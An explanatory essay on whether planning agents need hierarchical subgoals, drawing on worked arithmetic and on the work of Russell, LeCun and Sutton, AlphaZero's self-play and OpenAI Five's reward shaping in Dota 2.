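# Whether capable planning agents need hierarchical subgoals

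## Plans, subgoals and the value of a position

A planning agent is a program, robot or person that chooses what to do now to achieve a later result. The study of such agents is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) listed planning as one of the five main areas of work on making computers solve difficult problems, along with search, pattern recognition, learning and induction.

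An agent with a distant goal can divide the task into stages, called subgoals, and aim at one at a time, as a traveller from Lisbon to Warsaw might first think only about getting to Paris. It can instead judge each choice by how much it raises the chance of final success, without using subgoals. People mostly describe their own plans in stages. The strongest Go programs rate single moves by the chance of winning the whole game, and they play far better than the human champions. Researchers disagree about whether a capable agent with a distant goal needs subgoals.

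### The working vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions rather than from examples of right answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the basic loop, in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings (in a board game, the position), acts, receives a number that rates the immediate consequence, and enters a new state.

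The *goal* is the final result the agent is trying to achieve, such as winning a game or getting a letter into the right letterbox across town. A *primitive action* is the smallest choice the agent can make, such as placing one stone in Go. A *policy* is the rule that maps a situation to an action. Braking at a red light, for example, is part of a driver's policy. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. The *horizon* is the number of steps between an action and the result used to judge it. If a chess player gives up a pawn for an attack that succeeds fifteen moves later, the horizon is fifteen moves.

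The number that comes back after each action is the *reward*. In Go, a designer may set it at 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, including every move along the way. High reward now can be a poor guide. Bista gives the case of a drone that relays wireless signals. If it hovers over a dense cluster of users it earns a high reward at each moment, while its battery runs down; if it flies off to recharge it earns less for a while and saves the mission. For this reason an agent maximises the return G, the sum of all the rewards still to come:

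G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number usually just below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. Someone who finds £99 today as good as £100 tomorrow has a daily discount factor of 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01. A discount factor that looks close to 1 can therefore still make a distant goal nearly worthless to the agent.

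Outcomes are rarely certain, and an agent has to average over them. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes after one multiplies each by its probability: a raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning £50 has an expected value of 50p. In Go, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and no discount, the expected value of a move is simply the probability of winning after it. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the return that follows from a situation. For a state s and a policy π, the exact quantity is

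V(s) = E[G | s, π],

the expected return of an agent that starts in s and acts by π from there on. A club player who glances at a chess position and reckons that White wins it seven times in ten is using a rough value function. The values of neighbouring states hang together, because the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An accurate value function therefore packs the whole future into one number, and an agent that has one need look only a single step ahead.

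An agent without a value for each position can look further ahead instead. *Tree search* is planning by trying out sequences of future actions in a model and comparing where they lead. In noughts and crosses, the first player has nine possible moves and the second has eight replies, which makes 72 sequences of two moves, and the tree keeps branching from there. Each imagined sequence is called a *rollout*. In a board game, the rules determine the result of each move. Elsewhere, the agent needs a *world model*, a learned predictor of what follows from an action, which lets it plan without acting. For example, a driver can predict that braking on ice will make the car slide, and avoid braking without having to test it. Search can also be combined with a value function. AlphaZero, a program for Go, chess and shogi, searches ahead and rates positions with a learned value function.

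A *subgoal* is an intermediate state or result that an agent aims at because it leads toward the final goal. In a *hierarchical agent*, one level picks subgoals or skills and a lower level carries them out. One kind of skill is an *option*, which runs for several steps and has its own rule for stopping. A *flat agent* chooses primitive actions, aiming only at the final goal or reward.

### A goal twelve steps away

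Suppose an agent has three choices at every step, its goal is twelve steps away, and only one sequence of choices leads there. A blind search, which uses no information about which choices lead toward the goal, may have to try all 3¹² = 531,441 sequences.

Three correct subgoals, the states the agent should be in after steps 3, 6 and 9, divide the problem into four legs of three steps each. Each leg has 3³ = 27 sequences, and since the agent can finish one leg before it starts the next, these numbers add instead of multiplying. The total is 4 × 27 = 108 sequences, fewer by a factor of almost 5,000. Minsky made the same calculation for a harder case. With ten branches at each point, a search of twenty steps might involve 10²⁰ trials, and four well-placed subgoals reduce this to 5 × 10⁴.

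The word "correct" carries most of the weight here. Somebody or something has to find the subgoals, and the 108 leaves that work out. Let the agent choose each of its three subgoals from 20 candidates. It then has 20 possible first legs, 400 from a first candidate to a second, 400 from a second to a third, and 20 from a third to the goal. That makes 840 legs and 840 × 27 = 22,680 sequences. The saving has dropped from a factor of almost 5,000 to about 23, and with 99 candidates for each subgoal the agent would examine more sequences than blind search does. (The count supposes a separate search for every leg. An agent that noted every state it came upon could check all 20 candidates in one search of 27 sequences, and would get by with 61 searches, or 1,647 sequences. It cannot share the work in this way where each leg needs its own trial, as when a robot has to walk from one point to another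 to show that it can.)

The longer the problem, the more bad guesses a planner can make about subgoals and still save search. In Minsky's example, a planner could fail a million times to find its subgoals and still reduce its search by a factor in the billions. The savings still depend on finding good subgoals. Planning research has long used macros, fixed sequences of primitive actions that a planner treats as one step. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014) credits Korf with proving in 1987 that carefully chosen macros can reduce search exponentially.

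*Divide-and-Conquer Monte Carlo Tree Search For Goal-Directed Planning* (Parascandolo, Buesing et al., 2020) describes a planner for mazes that shows how much the choice of subgoal matters. The planner is based on the idea that the first action of a hundred-step plan is very hard to judge, because judging it requires knowing how well the other 99 steps can go, which is only slightly easier than the original problem. A subgoal in the middle leaves two much shorter problems. The planner rates a subgoal by multiplying the probability of reaching it by the probability of reaching the goal from there. If an agent reaches a far room directly one time in ten, but reaches the doorway with probability 0.9 and the room from the doorway with probability 0.8, the plan through the doorway succeeds with probability at least 0.72. Planners can therefore use subgoals and value functions together, as this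 one does when it picks subgoals by their value.

The planner still has to find the doorway. On a grid of 21 by 21 squares, any of the 441 squares could be a subgoal, and testing every pair would take 194,481 evaluations. Parascandolo and colleagues allowed the planner 200. With untrained networks, both their planner and the conventional one they compared it with solved fewer than 2 per cent of the mazes. Both did far better once the networks had learned from earlier mazes which squares to propose and how to rate them. The experiment shows that the difficulty lay in learning where to search, but because both planners searched over subgoals, it does not show how an agent without any would have fared.

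With a perfect value function, an agent does not need subgoals to solve the twelve-step problem. At each step it evaluates the three states it could move to and chooses the best. This takes 36 evaluations over the twelve steps, a third of the 108 sequences it would have to search if it were given three correct subgoals. In general, with b choices per step and a goal d steps away, a perfect value function reduces the work from the order of bᵈ to the order of b × d.

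A good estimate of the distance to the goal makes it harder for intermediate targets to speed up planning, but they can still help. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) reports experiments on robots that must cross a shared map without colliding. One kind of planner moved each robot from place to place. Another grouped neighbouring places into corridors, rings and open areas and planned from group to group, which gave it fewer steps to plan but more choices at each. In blind search, where planning time depends mostly on the number of steps, grouping made planning clearly faster. The experimenters then gave both kinds of planner a good estimate of the remaining distance, the sum of the robots' shortest paths ignoring collisions. On random maps of 200 places with ten robots, grouping still helped when the map had few connections and the robots often blocked each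 other. On maps with 300 connections, the estimate was close to perfect and the planners without grouping were significantly faster. A program had divided these random maps into groups, not very well. On the floor plan of a real building, which a person had divided by hand, planning with grouping was again faster once there were about nine robots.

In that experiment the estimate came almost free, from a shortest-path calculation. Usually an agent has to learn its value function, and the 36 evaluations leave out that work just as the 108 sequences left out the work of finding subgoals. Consider how an agent might learn one for the twelve-step problem. It starts with an estimate of zero for every state except the goal, which counts as 1. After each step it moves the estimate for the state s that it has just left a little way toward the estimate for the state s′ that it has reached:

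V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)],

where α is a small fraction. An agent that chooses at random hits the goal once in 531,441 attempts on average. Its first success raises the estimate for one state only, the one just before the goal, and the second success reaches one state further back. For a single problem that nobody will ever pose again, learning in this way costs more than the blind search it would replace. It pays when the estimates serve many times over, as in a game that a program plays against itself millions of times, or when a neural network can carry them across to new states that resemble the old ones.

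Both sides agree that a perfect value function makes subgoals unnecessary and that correct subgoals make a long search short. The dispute is largely about how much effort each takes to obtain. Both take some, and which takes less may well depend on the kind of problem.

### Four questions in one

"Are subgoals needed?" runs together at least four questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

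The engineering question is whether designers must build subgoals into the agent, with a separate level that picks them, as in the maze planner. Whether an agent must use subgoals in training is a separate question. A designer can reward an agent for intermediate results while it learns, then give it only the final goal when it runs. Similarly, a chess coach may drill a pupil for months on reaching won endgames, and the pupil may later play whole games by feel.

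Another question is whether subgoals must occur, by design or through learning, in the agent's internal computation. An agent with a flat design could still have them, since a trained network might represent a state several steps ahead and choose actions to reach it, even if its code contains no explicit subgoals. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's internal representations, and ideally alter them and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. A final question is whether subgoals must appear in what the agent tells people. A navigation program can compute the shortest route over thousands of small road segments and only afterwards summarise it for the driver as a motorway, a bridge and an exit. Those landmarks help the driver follow and check the route, but the program did not use them to find it. An agent's list of milestones is therefore weak evidence of how it arrived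 at its plan.

A subgoal in this sense also differs from an *instrumental goal*, which an agent pursues because it serves many different ends. A subgoal helps the agent find or carry out a particular plan, and the agent can drop it when the plan changes. A drone flying to a village behind a hill may aim first for a gap in the ridge that is irrelevant to its next errand, whereas a charged battery is useful on every errand. A goal can be both, as when the drone makes the charging station its next stop. But a drone with a low battery may also fly to the charger only because its value function assigns higher values to states with a full battery. It then acts as if it had an instrumental goal without having set itself a subgoal. An agent designed without subgoals can therefore still have instrumental goals.

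Some researchers think long plans need explicit subgoals because search grows too fast, and reward comes too late, for an agent to plan for a distant goal all at once. Others favour planning directly toward the final goal. They argue that a good enough estimate of the final outcome can replace intermediate targets, which may be badly chosen and mislead the agent. A third view is that trained agents develop subgoals because they are useful, without designers building them in.

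## The case that long plans need subgoals

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, starts from the number of choices in a human life. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), he said that a Go player has a couple of hundred legal moves at any point in a game, and that the game lasts a couple of hundred moves. A person has about 600 muscles and can, physically at least, set each of them about ten times a second. That makes 6,000 choices a second, and trillions in a plan that takes years to carry out. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, he estimated that a five-year PhD takes about a trillion motor steps, including every finger movement used to type the thesis.

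The trillion figure counts simultaneous muscle movements separately, so it overstates the length of the plan. At ten settings a second, five years contain about 1.6 billion moments, with 600 muscle settings to choose at each. That is still about eight million times as long as a game of Go. If an agent discounted rewards at each moment, it would need a discount factor of about 0.9999999994 for the degree to be worth even 37 per cent of its full value on the first day.

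Russell brought up the muscles to explain why success at Go had not carried over to ordinary life, but the number of actions involved does not by itself show that an agent needs subgoals. His argument also depends on limited computing power. Earlier in the Future of Life Institute conversation, he said that an agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best strategy for the entire universe, take the first action, observe the result and recalculate, roughly once a millisecond. Neither people nor computers can do this. He thinks people cope by planning at several levels of abstraction and leaving the muscles until later. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he contrasted AlphaGo, which can look 60 or more moves ahead, with a drive to work, which takes tens of millions of motor decisions. He counted dozens of levels in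 human planning, from small movements of the steering wheel to a week-long project to bringing up children. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, named decision-making over long timescales among the breakthroughs that general-purpose AI still needed.

In *Life*, a lecture to planning researchers, Russell gave two reasons why levels help. First, they separate matters that have little to do with each other. Once a speaker has decided to say "tongue", the movements that produce the t do not depend on anything else in the speaker's life. Second, they let an agent look further ahead. The decision to go to a conference stands for some three billion muscle actions over about five and a half days, so an agent that compares two conferences looks days ahead with a single comparison. This works only if the agent can tell roughly how a conference will turn out without going through the muscle actions.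 Russell thinks it usually can, because large decisions have a big and fairly predictable effect on how well things go, and a plan needs detail only for the near future.

People get many of the levels from language. A twelve-year-old who wants to understand the laws of physics already knows the phrase "doing a PhD" and smaller ones such as "taking a course" or "reading a book". In June 2020, Russell told the Future of Life Institute that without such a stock of actions, a person would be "completely unable to formulate plans of any length". He added that AI researchers did not really understand how a machine could acquire such a vocabulary and plan with it. Language models have since learned the vocabulary from human writing, but that does not mean they can plan with it.

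The argument also led to a prediction that failed. As Russell told the Lex Fridman Podcast, researchers had expected that a strong Go program would have to divide the board as people do, into perhaps five to ten loosely connected parts, analyse each part and then work out how the parts affect one another. They hoped the method would carry over to daily life, where work, home and shopping are also loosely connected. AlphaGo beat the human champions without any such division in its design, which Russell found "a little bit disappointing". He considers a few hundred moves a short plan, so the result doesn't refute the argument from scale. OpenAI Five, which learned the much longer video game Dota 2 without a separate level for subgoals, is harder to reconcile with that argument. Still, Go shows that people may need subgoals for a problem that a machine can solve in another way.

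### Filling in a plan for the airport

A *hierarchical task network* represents levels of action in a form that a program can plan with. For each high-level action, it lists the sequences of smaller actions, called refinements, that would carry it out. Refinements may themselves contain high-level actions. In Russell's example, a traveller near San Francisco starts with a single action, Act, which stands for everything still to be done. The planner can refine it into "go to San Francisco airport, then Act" or "go to Oakland airport, then Act". It can then refine going to San Francisco airport into "walk to the station, take the train to the airport", and continue until only primitive actions are left.

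The saving depends on whether the planner can safely choose an airport before working out the details. It can if the network has the *downward refinement property*, which means that every high-level plan that appears to succeed has at least one refinement into primitive actions that does succeed. Russell called this the "Holy Grail" of such planning, because a planner using such a network never needs to undo a high-level choice.

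The property can easily fail. Suppose the network describes "go to San Francisco airport" only as an action after which the traveller is at the airport. On a day when the trains are on strike and the car is at the garage, "go to the airport, then fly" looks like a good plan but has no working refinement. The planner discovers this only after trying every way of getting there. Bacchus and Yang, whom Russell cited, warned in 1991 that it was naive to expect the property to hold in general.

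Russell's answer was a theorem that he and two colleagues, Bhaskara Marthi and Jason Wolfe, proved in 2007: if everything the network asserts about its high-level actions is true, the property always holds. A true description gives the *reachable set* of an action, all the states in which the agent could end up by carrying it out in one way or another. For an action h₁ followed by an action h₂, the reachable set from a state s is

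Reach(s, h₁h₂) = the union of Reach(s′, h₂) over all s′ in Reach(s, h₁).

If the goal lies in this set, the agent can use h₁ to reach some state s′ from which h₂ can take it to the goal. The agent, not chance or an opponent, decides which state h₁ leads to, so it can choose s′. On the day of the strike, "go to San Francisco airport" would have an empty reachable set, so the plan would no longer appear to succeed.

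With the theorem, the difficult part becomes describing correctly what each high-level action can do, because the exact set of states it can reach may be too complicated to write down. Russell and his colleagues therefore used two descriptions. The optimistic one includes every state the action might reach, and the pessimistic one includes only states it can certainly reach. The planner drops a plan if even the optimistic description excludes the goal, commits to it if the pessimistic description includes the goal, and otherwise works out the plan in more detail.

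They tried this on a simulated gripper that rearranges blocks in a small warehouse. The gripper cannot pass through blocks and can turn round only in the top row. The optimistic description of "go to this square" assumes that the gripper will get there. The pessimistic description assumes this only if the square is free and the top row is clear. On a problem that took 90 steps to solve, neither a flat search nor a hierarchical search without these descriptions finished within 10,000 seconds. So a hierarchy was not enough without knowledge of what the high-level actions could achieve. That knowledge was easier to get in this warehouse because nothing was hidden or left to chance, and Russell listed uncertainty and hidden information among the things the method did not yet cover.

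### Options and their values

In reinforcement learning, the usual form of a high-level action is the option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option has three parts: an *initiation set*, the states in which it can start; a *policy*, which picks the actions while it runs; and a *termination condition*, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. The option "walk to the door" can start anywhere in the room, moves the agent toward the door, and stops when the agent reaches it.

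To plan with an option, an agent needs a model of it, which has two parts. The first, r(s, o), is the expected discounted reward that the agent collects while option o runs from state s. The second, p(s′ | s, o), is the probability that the option stops in state s′, with each case multiplied by γᵏ if it takes k steps. The best value that the agent can get from s by choosing among options is then

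V(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all the states s′ in which the option might stop. This is a Bellman equation, the name for the relation between the values of neighbouring states, here with options in place of single steps. A primitive action fits into it as an option that always stops after one step.

Take a robot that receives a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal and nothing before, with γ = 0.9. It can walk to a door five steps away, and from the door the goal is four steps further. The door is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, because the reward arrives on the fourth step, and the option of walking to it is worth 0.9⁵ × 0.729 = 0.430. The robot can also walk two steps to a hatch, which is unlocked half the time. From an unlocked hatch the goal is three steps away, so that state is worth 0.9² = 0.81. From a locked one the way round takes ten steps,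 and the state is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.387. The option of trying the hatch is therefore worth

0.9² × (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.387) = 0.485,

and the robot should try it. It has compared two routes of up to twelve steps without examining any single step in either.

Options can also help an agent learn values faster. In the twelve-step problem, each success raised the estimate for only one more state, counting back from the goal. In *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024) let an agent plan over subgoals first, then use the resulting values to update those of ordinary states. They tested this in a four-room maze, with the doorways and the goal as subgoals. After one episode of random wandering, the simplest flat learner had changed its estimate only for the last move before the goal. With subgoal values added, it had received feedback on every move it had tried. A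 stronger flat learner also found the shortest path much sooner with subgoal values than without them. But the researchers chose the subgoals themselves and trained the models of how to get from one to another in advance, so the comparison leaves out the work needed for both.

Russell also addresses the idea that a good value function makes subgoals unnecessary. His example is a computer game in which peasants gather gold and wood. While a peasant is on its way to a forest, the distance left is a natural measure of progress. But "on the way to the forest" describes the peasant's program rather than the surrounding world, so a value function based only on the state of the world cannot use it. The value of a step toward the forest also does not depend on how much gold is in store, so an agent that learns a separate estimate for this stretch can ignore the gold. On this argument, subgoals make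 a value function simple enough to learn. In Russell's system, a programmer had written the routine (choose a forest, walk there, get the wood, walk back, drop it off), and the agent learned only how to make the choices left open. A flat agent with a memory might learn to keep track of the stage it has reached by itself.

### Levels of prediction and self-made subgoals

Yann LeCun reaches a similar conclusion from the difficulty of prediction. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an agent that plans with a learned world model. If such a model predicts one step at a time, and each prediction is right with probability 0.999, all 1,000 predictions in a chain are right only about 37 per cent of the time. Lo and colleagues note that, in practice, learned models often produce states that could never occur when they run for many steps.

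LeCun's remedy is a stack of world models. The lowest one predicts the next moments in detail, and each higher one predicts further ahead and keeps only what is predictable at that range. A traveller can predict fairly well that the drive to the airport will take about an hour, even though nobody can foresee the position of every car on the road. To plan, the top level searches for a sequence of abstract states that leads to the goal. Those states become targets for the level below, and the process repeats down to primitive actions. If ten predictions at the top are each right with probability 0.95, the whole chain is right about 60 per cent of the time. The gain depends on the higher model having learned which details it can safely leave out. LeCun's paper proposed this design but did not test it.

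In that design people decide that there will be levels, and training determines what they contain. Sutton wants the agent to set its own subgoals too. He has long argued against building human knowledge into AI systems, so he doesn't accept a programmer's list of subgoals as a solution. In 2022 he and several colleagues proposed *reward-respecting subtasks* to correct a fault in the usual way of training an option. An agent that learns only to reach a doorway as fast as possible ignores any penalties along the way. Suppose an ordinary step carries a penalty of 1 and a muddy step a penalty of 5. The shortest way to the door has three steps of each kind, for a total penalty of 18, while a dry way of ten steps has a total of 10. The agent trained for speed learns the muddy way, and a planner that later uses this option will underrate the doorway. In a reward-respecting subtask the agent still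 counts all the ordinary rewards and penalties, and when it stops it adds the estimated value of the state it is in and a bonus for having reached the doorway, so it learns the dry way.

Sutton's 2025 OaK (options and knowledge) proposal makes this part of a continuing cycle. The agent learns to detect features of its situation, such as an open door. It picks features that seem to matter and sets itself the subtask of bringing each one about. It learns an option for each subtask and a model of each option, then plans with the models. A feature's usefulness in planning then helps determine whether the agent keeps it. If this worked, an agent would need subgoals, but its designers would not have to supply them. Sutton offered OaK as a vision of a complete agent. It depends on neural networks that can keep learning reliably for as long as they run, which he counted among the parts still missing.

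### What a fixed subgoal costs

A robot on an open grid has to reach a square six east and four north of its start, which takes 10 steps. Its planner uses landmarks as subgoals, and the only one nearby is three squares east and two south of the start. The robot needs 5 steps to get to the landmark and 9 more to reach the goal, 14 in all. If its battery lasts for 12 steps, the robot can reach the goal directly, but it stops two squares short if it goes through the landmark.

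Lo and colleagues point to this weakness in a planner that Mann and colleagues published in 2015, which used landmarks as subgoals. Planning over landmarks was provably more efficient, but the resulting policy could only travel from one landmark to the next. Adding landmarks would improve the routes, but the extra computation would offset part of the saving. Hierarchical task networks are limited in the same way, because they can only refine what somebody has put in. If a network contains only two airports, it can't produce a plan that uses a third or that replaces the trip with a phone call.

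Defenders of subgoals reply that an agent need not carry out every subgoal to the end. Sutton, Precup and Singh already let an agent interrupt an option as soon as another looks better. Suppose the robot also has an option "walk to the goal", which can start only within nine steps of the goal. It starts ten steps away, so it sets off for the landmark. If its first step is east, it is then nine steps from the goal, so it switches options and arrives after ten steps in total. An agent can also keep all its primitive actions alongside its options. The best policy is then still available, though the agent has more choices to compare at every point.

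Lo and colleagues used subgoals only as advice. Their agent chooses primitive actions throughout, and the values of nearby subgoals change the reward that it learns from. For a step from state s to state s′ with reward R, the new reward is

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ(s) is the value of s as estimated from the subgoals. The agent gets a little extra for a step that the subgoals favour and loses a little for one they do not. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel in pairs until only −Φ of the starting state remains, and that is the same whatever the agent does. The extra rewards therefore cannot change which policy is best, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. In the landmark example, a robot that learns in this way might lean toward the landmark at first, but 10 steps would remain the best answer and it could still learn it.

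The guarantee covers what learning should eventually achieve, but not how long it takes. Lo and colleagues found that their agent did well with somewhat poor subgoals, but that very badly chosen ones could make it perform worse. The choice of subgoals therefore matters even when they are only advice, and nobody has a dependable way to choose them. Russell ended his 2013 lecture by asking where high-level actions come from, and suggested that agents would have to build them up gradually from partial knowledge. In 2024, for a test in which a ball must get past obstacles, Lo and colleagues placed the subgoals more or less at random, ensuring only that they were spread out and not inside walls.

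## The case for planning straight toward the final goal

An agent that aims only at its final goal avoids the risk of choosing bad subgoals. A theorem about what these flat agents can do supports this design, as do programs that learned to play long games without a separate level for subgoals.

### What the theory guarantees

The theorem applies when the agent observes the full state, meaning everything that affects what can happen next. The effect of an action then depends only on the present state. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the discount factor is below 1, at least one flat policy is optimal from every starting state, so no hierarchical policy can have a higher expected return.

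A hierarchical robot leaving a house might turn left in the hallway when its subgoal is the kitchen door and right when its subgoal is the garden door. Its final goal is the same in both cases, so one of the two turns must be at least as good as the other, and a flat policy can take that turn every time. The same holds in every other state, so the robot can follow a list of one best action per state without remembering any subgoal. A robot that sees only part of the state may need to remember what it has observed, but it can do that without subgoals.

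The optimal value function V\* picks out these best actions. It satisfies the Bellman equation

V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. This is the earlier equation for options, with every option one step long.

The equation makes the value of the present move reflect a distant win. For example, a card game might give a reward of 1 for a win, with no discount. In a late position X, the best move wins with probability 0.9, so X is worth 0.9. One turn earlier, a bold move leads to X half the time and otherwise to a position worth 0.3, while a safe move leads to a position worth 0.5. The bold move is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the earlier position is worth 0.6 too. Calculating the value of the position before that requires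 only the 0.6, and so on back to the first move. In Go or chess, the next position depends on the opponent's best reply instead of shuffled cards.

The theorem guarantees that an optimal flat policy exists, but not that an agent can find it. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the number of possible positions as about 10⁴⁷ in chess and 10⁷¹ in shogi. No computer can store a value for each, so an agent has to estimate the values.

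### How AlphaZero plays and learns

AlphaZero learns such an estimate by playing against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of each game but no human games or strategic advice. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, as a first guess at what to try, and a value v, which estimates the final result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

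Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play through the tree of positions that the search has already examined. At every position s on the way, it takes the move a with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that took move a from position s, P(s, a) is the network's probability for that move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that took it, N(s) is the total for all moves from s, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far, and the second favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has seldom tried. The formula comes from AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

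Suppose a position has two moves and c is 1. After 100 simulations, the search has taken move A 96 times, with an average value of 0.10, and move B 4 times, with an average of 0.05. The network gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. A scores 0.10 + 0.9 × 10/97 = 0.19, and B scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.25, so the next simulation tries B although its average is lower. If B's average stays at 0.05, the search returns to A after three more visits to B. If one of those visits returns a high value, B's average rises and the search keeps choosing B.

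Each simulation ends at a position not yet in the tree. The network estimates the position's value, and the program passes the estimate back along the line of play, reversing the sign at every other step because a gain for one player is a loss for the other. The program adds one to the visit count of each move on the line and updates the move's average value. Older chess programs instead assumed that each player would always choose the best reply, so a single badly misjudged position could determine the result of the whole search. Averaging tends to cancel out errors in different positions.

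When the simulations are finished, the program picks a move at random in proportion to the visits. In a match it simply plays the most visited move. At the end of a training game it knows the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1, and adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

for positions from the game, where p(a) is the network's probability for move a and π(a) is that move's share of the visits. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large network weights.) The first term pulls the value toward the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities toward the search's own choices, which are usually better than the network's first guess because the search has looked ahead. The improved network then guides the next search.

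In the twelve-step problem, information about success travelled back one state at a time. AlphaZero uses the final result as the target for positions throughout the game, so a single game provides information about the opening. That information is unreliable, because a player can make a good opening move and still lose through a blunder 80 moves later. AlphaZero needs a great many games to average out such accidents, and it played 44 million in chess, 24 million in shogi and 21 million in Go.

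This loop contains no subgoals. The search passes through intermediate positions, but none of them is a target, and the program can abandon its expected line of play after every move. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero played against, had much more human guidance. Its evaluation added up points for features such as pieces, pawn structure and king safety, so its programmers had in effect decided which intermediate results were worth having. AlphaZero had to learn the value of keeping a queen, for example, from wins and losses.

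In 100 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. The same method worked for chess, shogi and Go. This mattered most in Go, where, according to *Learning to Play*, nobody had managed to write rules of thumb good enough for a strong program.

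In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton drew a general conclusion from successes of this kind. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but in the long run the programs did worse than general methods of search and learning that could use ever more computing power. On this view, a designer's list of subgoals is also built-in knowledge and will eventually hold an agent back. These past cases don't prove that the next one will be the same. The argument also doesn't apply to subtasks that an agent learns to set itself, which Sutton still favours in his OaK proposal.

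### OpenAI Five

Board games are short, and a program can use their rules to look ahead. OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy the main building in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and most of the map is hidden from each team. The system chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a game, compared with around 150 moves in a game of Go.

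*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a flat design, in which no higher level set subgoals. Each hero had a copy of the same neural network, which took in the current observation, kept a memory of earlier ones, and produced an action and a value estimate. The network did not search ahead. It learned by playing 80 per cent of its games against itself and the rest against its earlier versions. Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019 and used as much computation as a machine would do in 770 days at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

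In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two games to professional teams at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that the human players abandoned. Both sides played a reduced version of the game, with 17 heroes instead of 117, and hand-written scripts decided which items OpenAI Five's heroes bought.

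In June 2018, before the matches against professionals, OpenAI wrote that researchers in the field, including its own, had generally believed that such long horizons would need fundamental advances such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. After working on the project, it thought they had underestimated existing algorithms, at least when run at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring.

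How far ahead was the system actually looking? One measure is the half-life of a reward, the delay after which it counts for half as much. With a discount factor of γ per step, a reward halves after n steps, where

γⁿ = ½, so n = ln 2 / (−ln γ).

For γ = 0.998, the half-life is 346 steps, or about 46 seconds at 7.5 steps a second. During training, OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997, which gives a half-life of 2,310 steps, or about five minutes. The paper that introduced the learning algorithm had used half-lives of at most half a second.

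Five minutes is still short compared with a whole game. A win 45 minutes away is almost nine half-lives away, so at the first move it counts for only about 0.2 per cent of its full value. Berner and colleagues later continued training an already trained agent with longer horizons, defining the horizon as the time in which a reward falls to about 37 per cent of its value. Play improved up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. With a 12-minute horizon, a win 45 minutes away counts for about 2 per cent. The system could learn plans that took many minutes to produce a reward, but at the start of a game the final victory had little direct influence on its actions.

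### Rewards on the way to the goal

Instead, rewards for intermediate results provided most of the guidance in the early game. OpenAI's staff drew up the list of rewards at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota 2. Winning brought each hero 5 points. Destroying an enemy defensive tower brought between 2.25 and 4.5, and destroying a barracks brought 6, more than the win itself. Heroes also earned points for gold, experience and health, and lost a point when they died. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40 per cent for every ten minutes of game time.

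With these weights and a half-life of five minutes, an outer tower that falls after ten minutes is worth about 0.35 points at the first move, thirty times as much as a win after 45 minutes, which is worth about 0.01. Even with a horizon of 12 minutes, the tower counts five times as much as the win. OpenAI Five was therefore maximising a sum that gave most of the weight to near-term results that people considered useful, and it would be misleading to describe it as planning straight toward victory from the first minute.

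Unlike the method that Lo and colleagues used, these rewards could also change which policy was best. Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on that method but noted that its guarantee did not apply. An agent could in principle have earned more by collecting towers and gold than by playing for the surest win.

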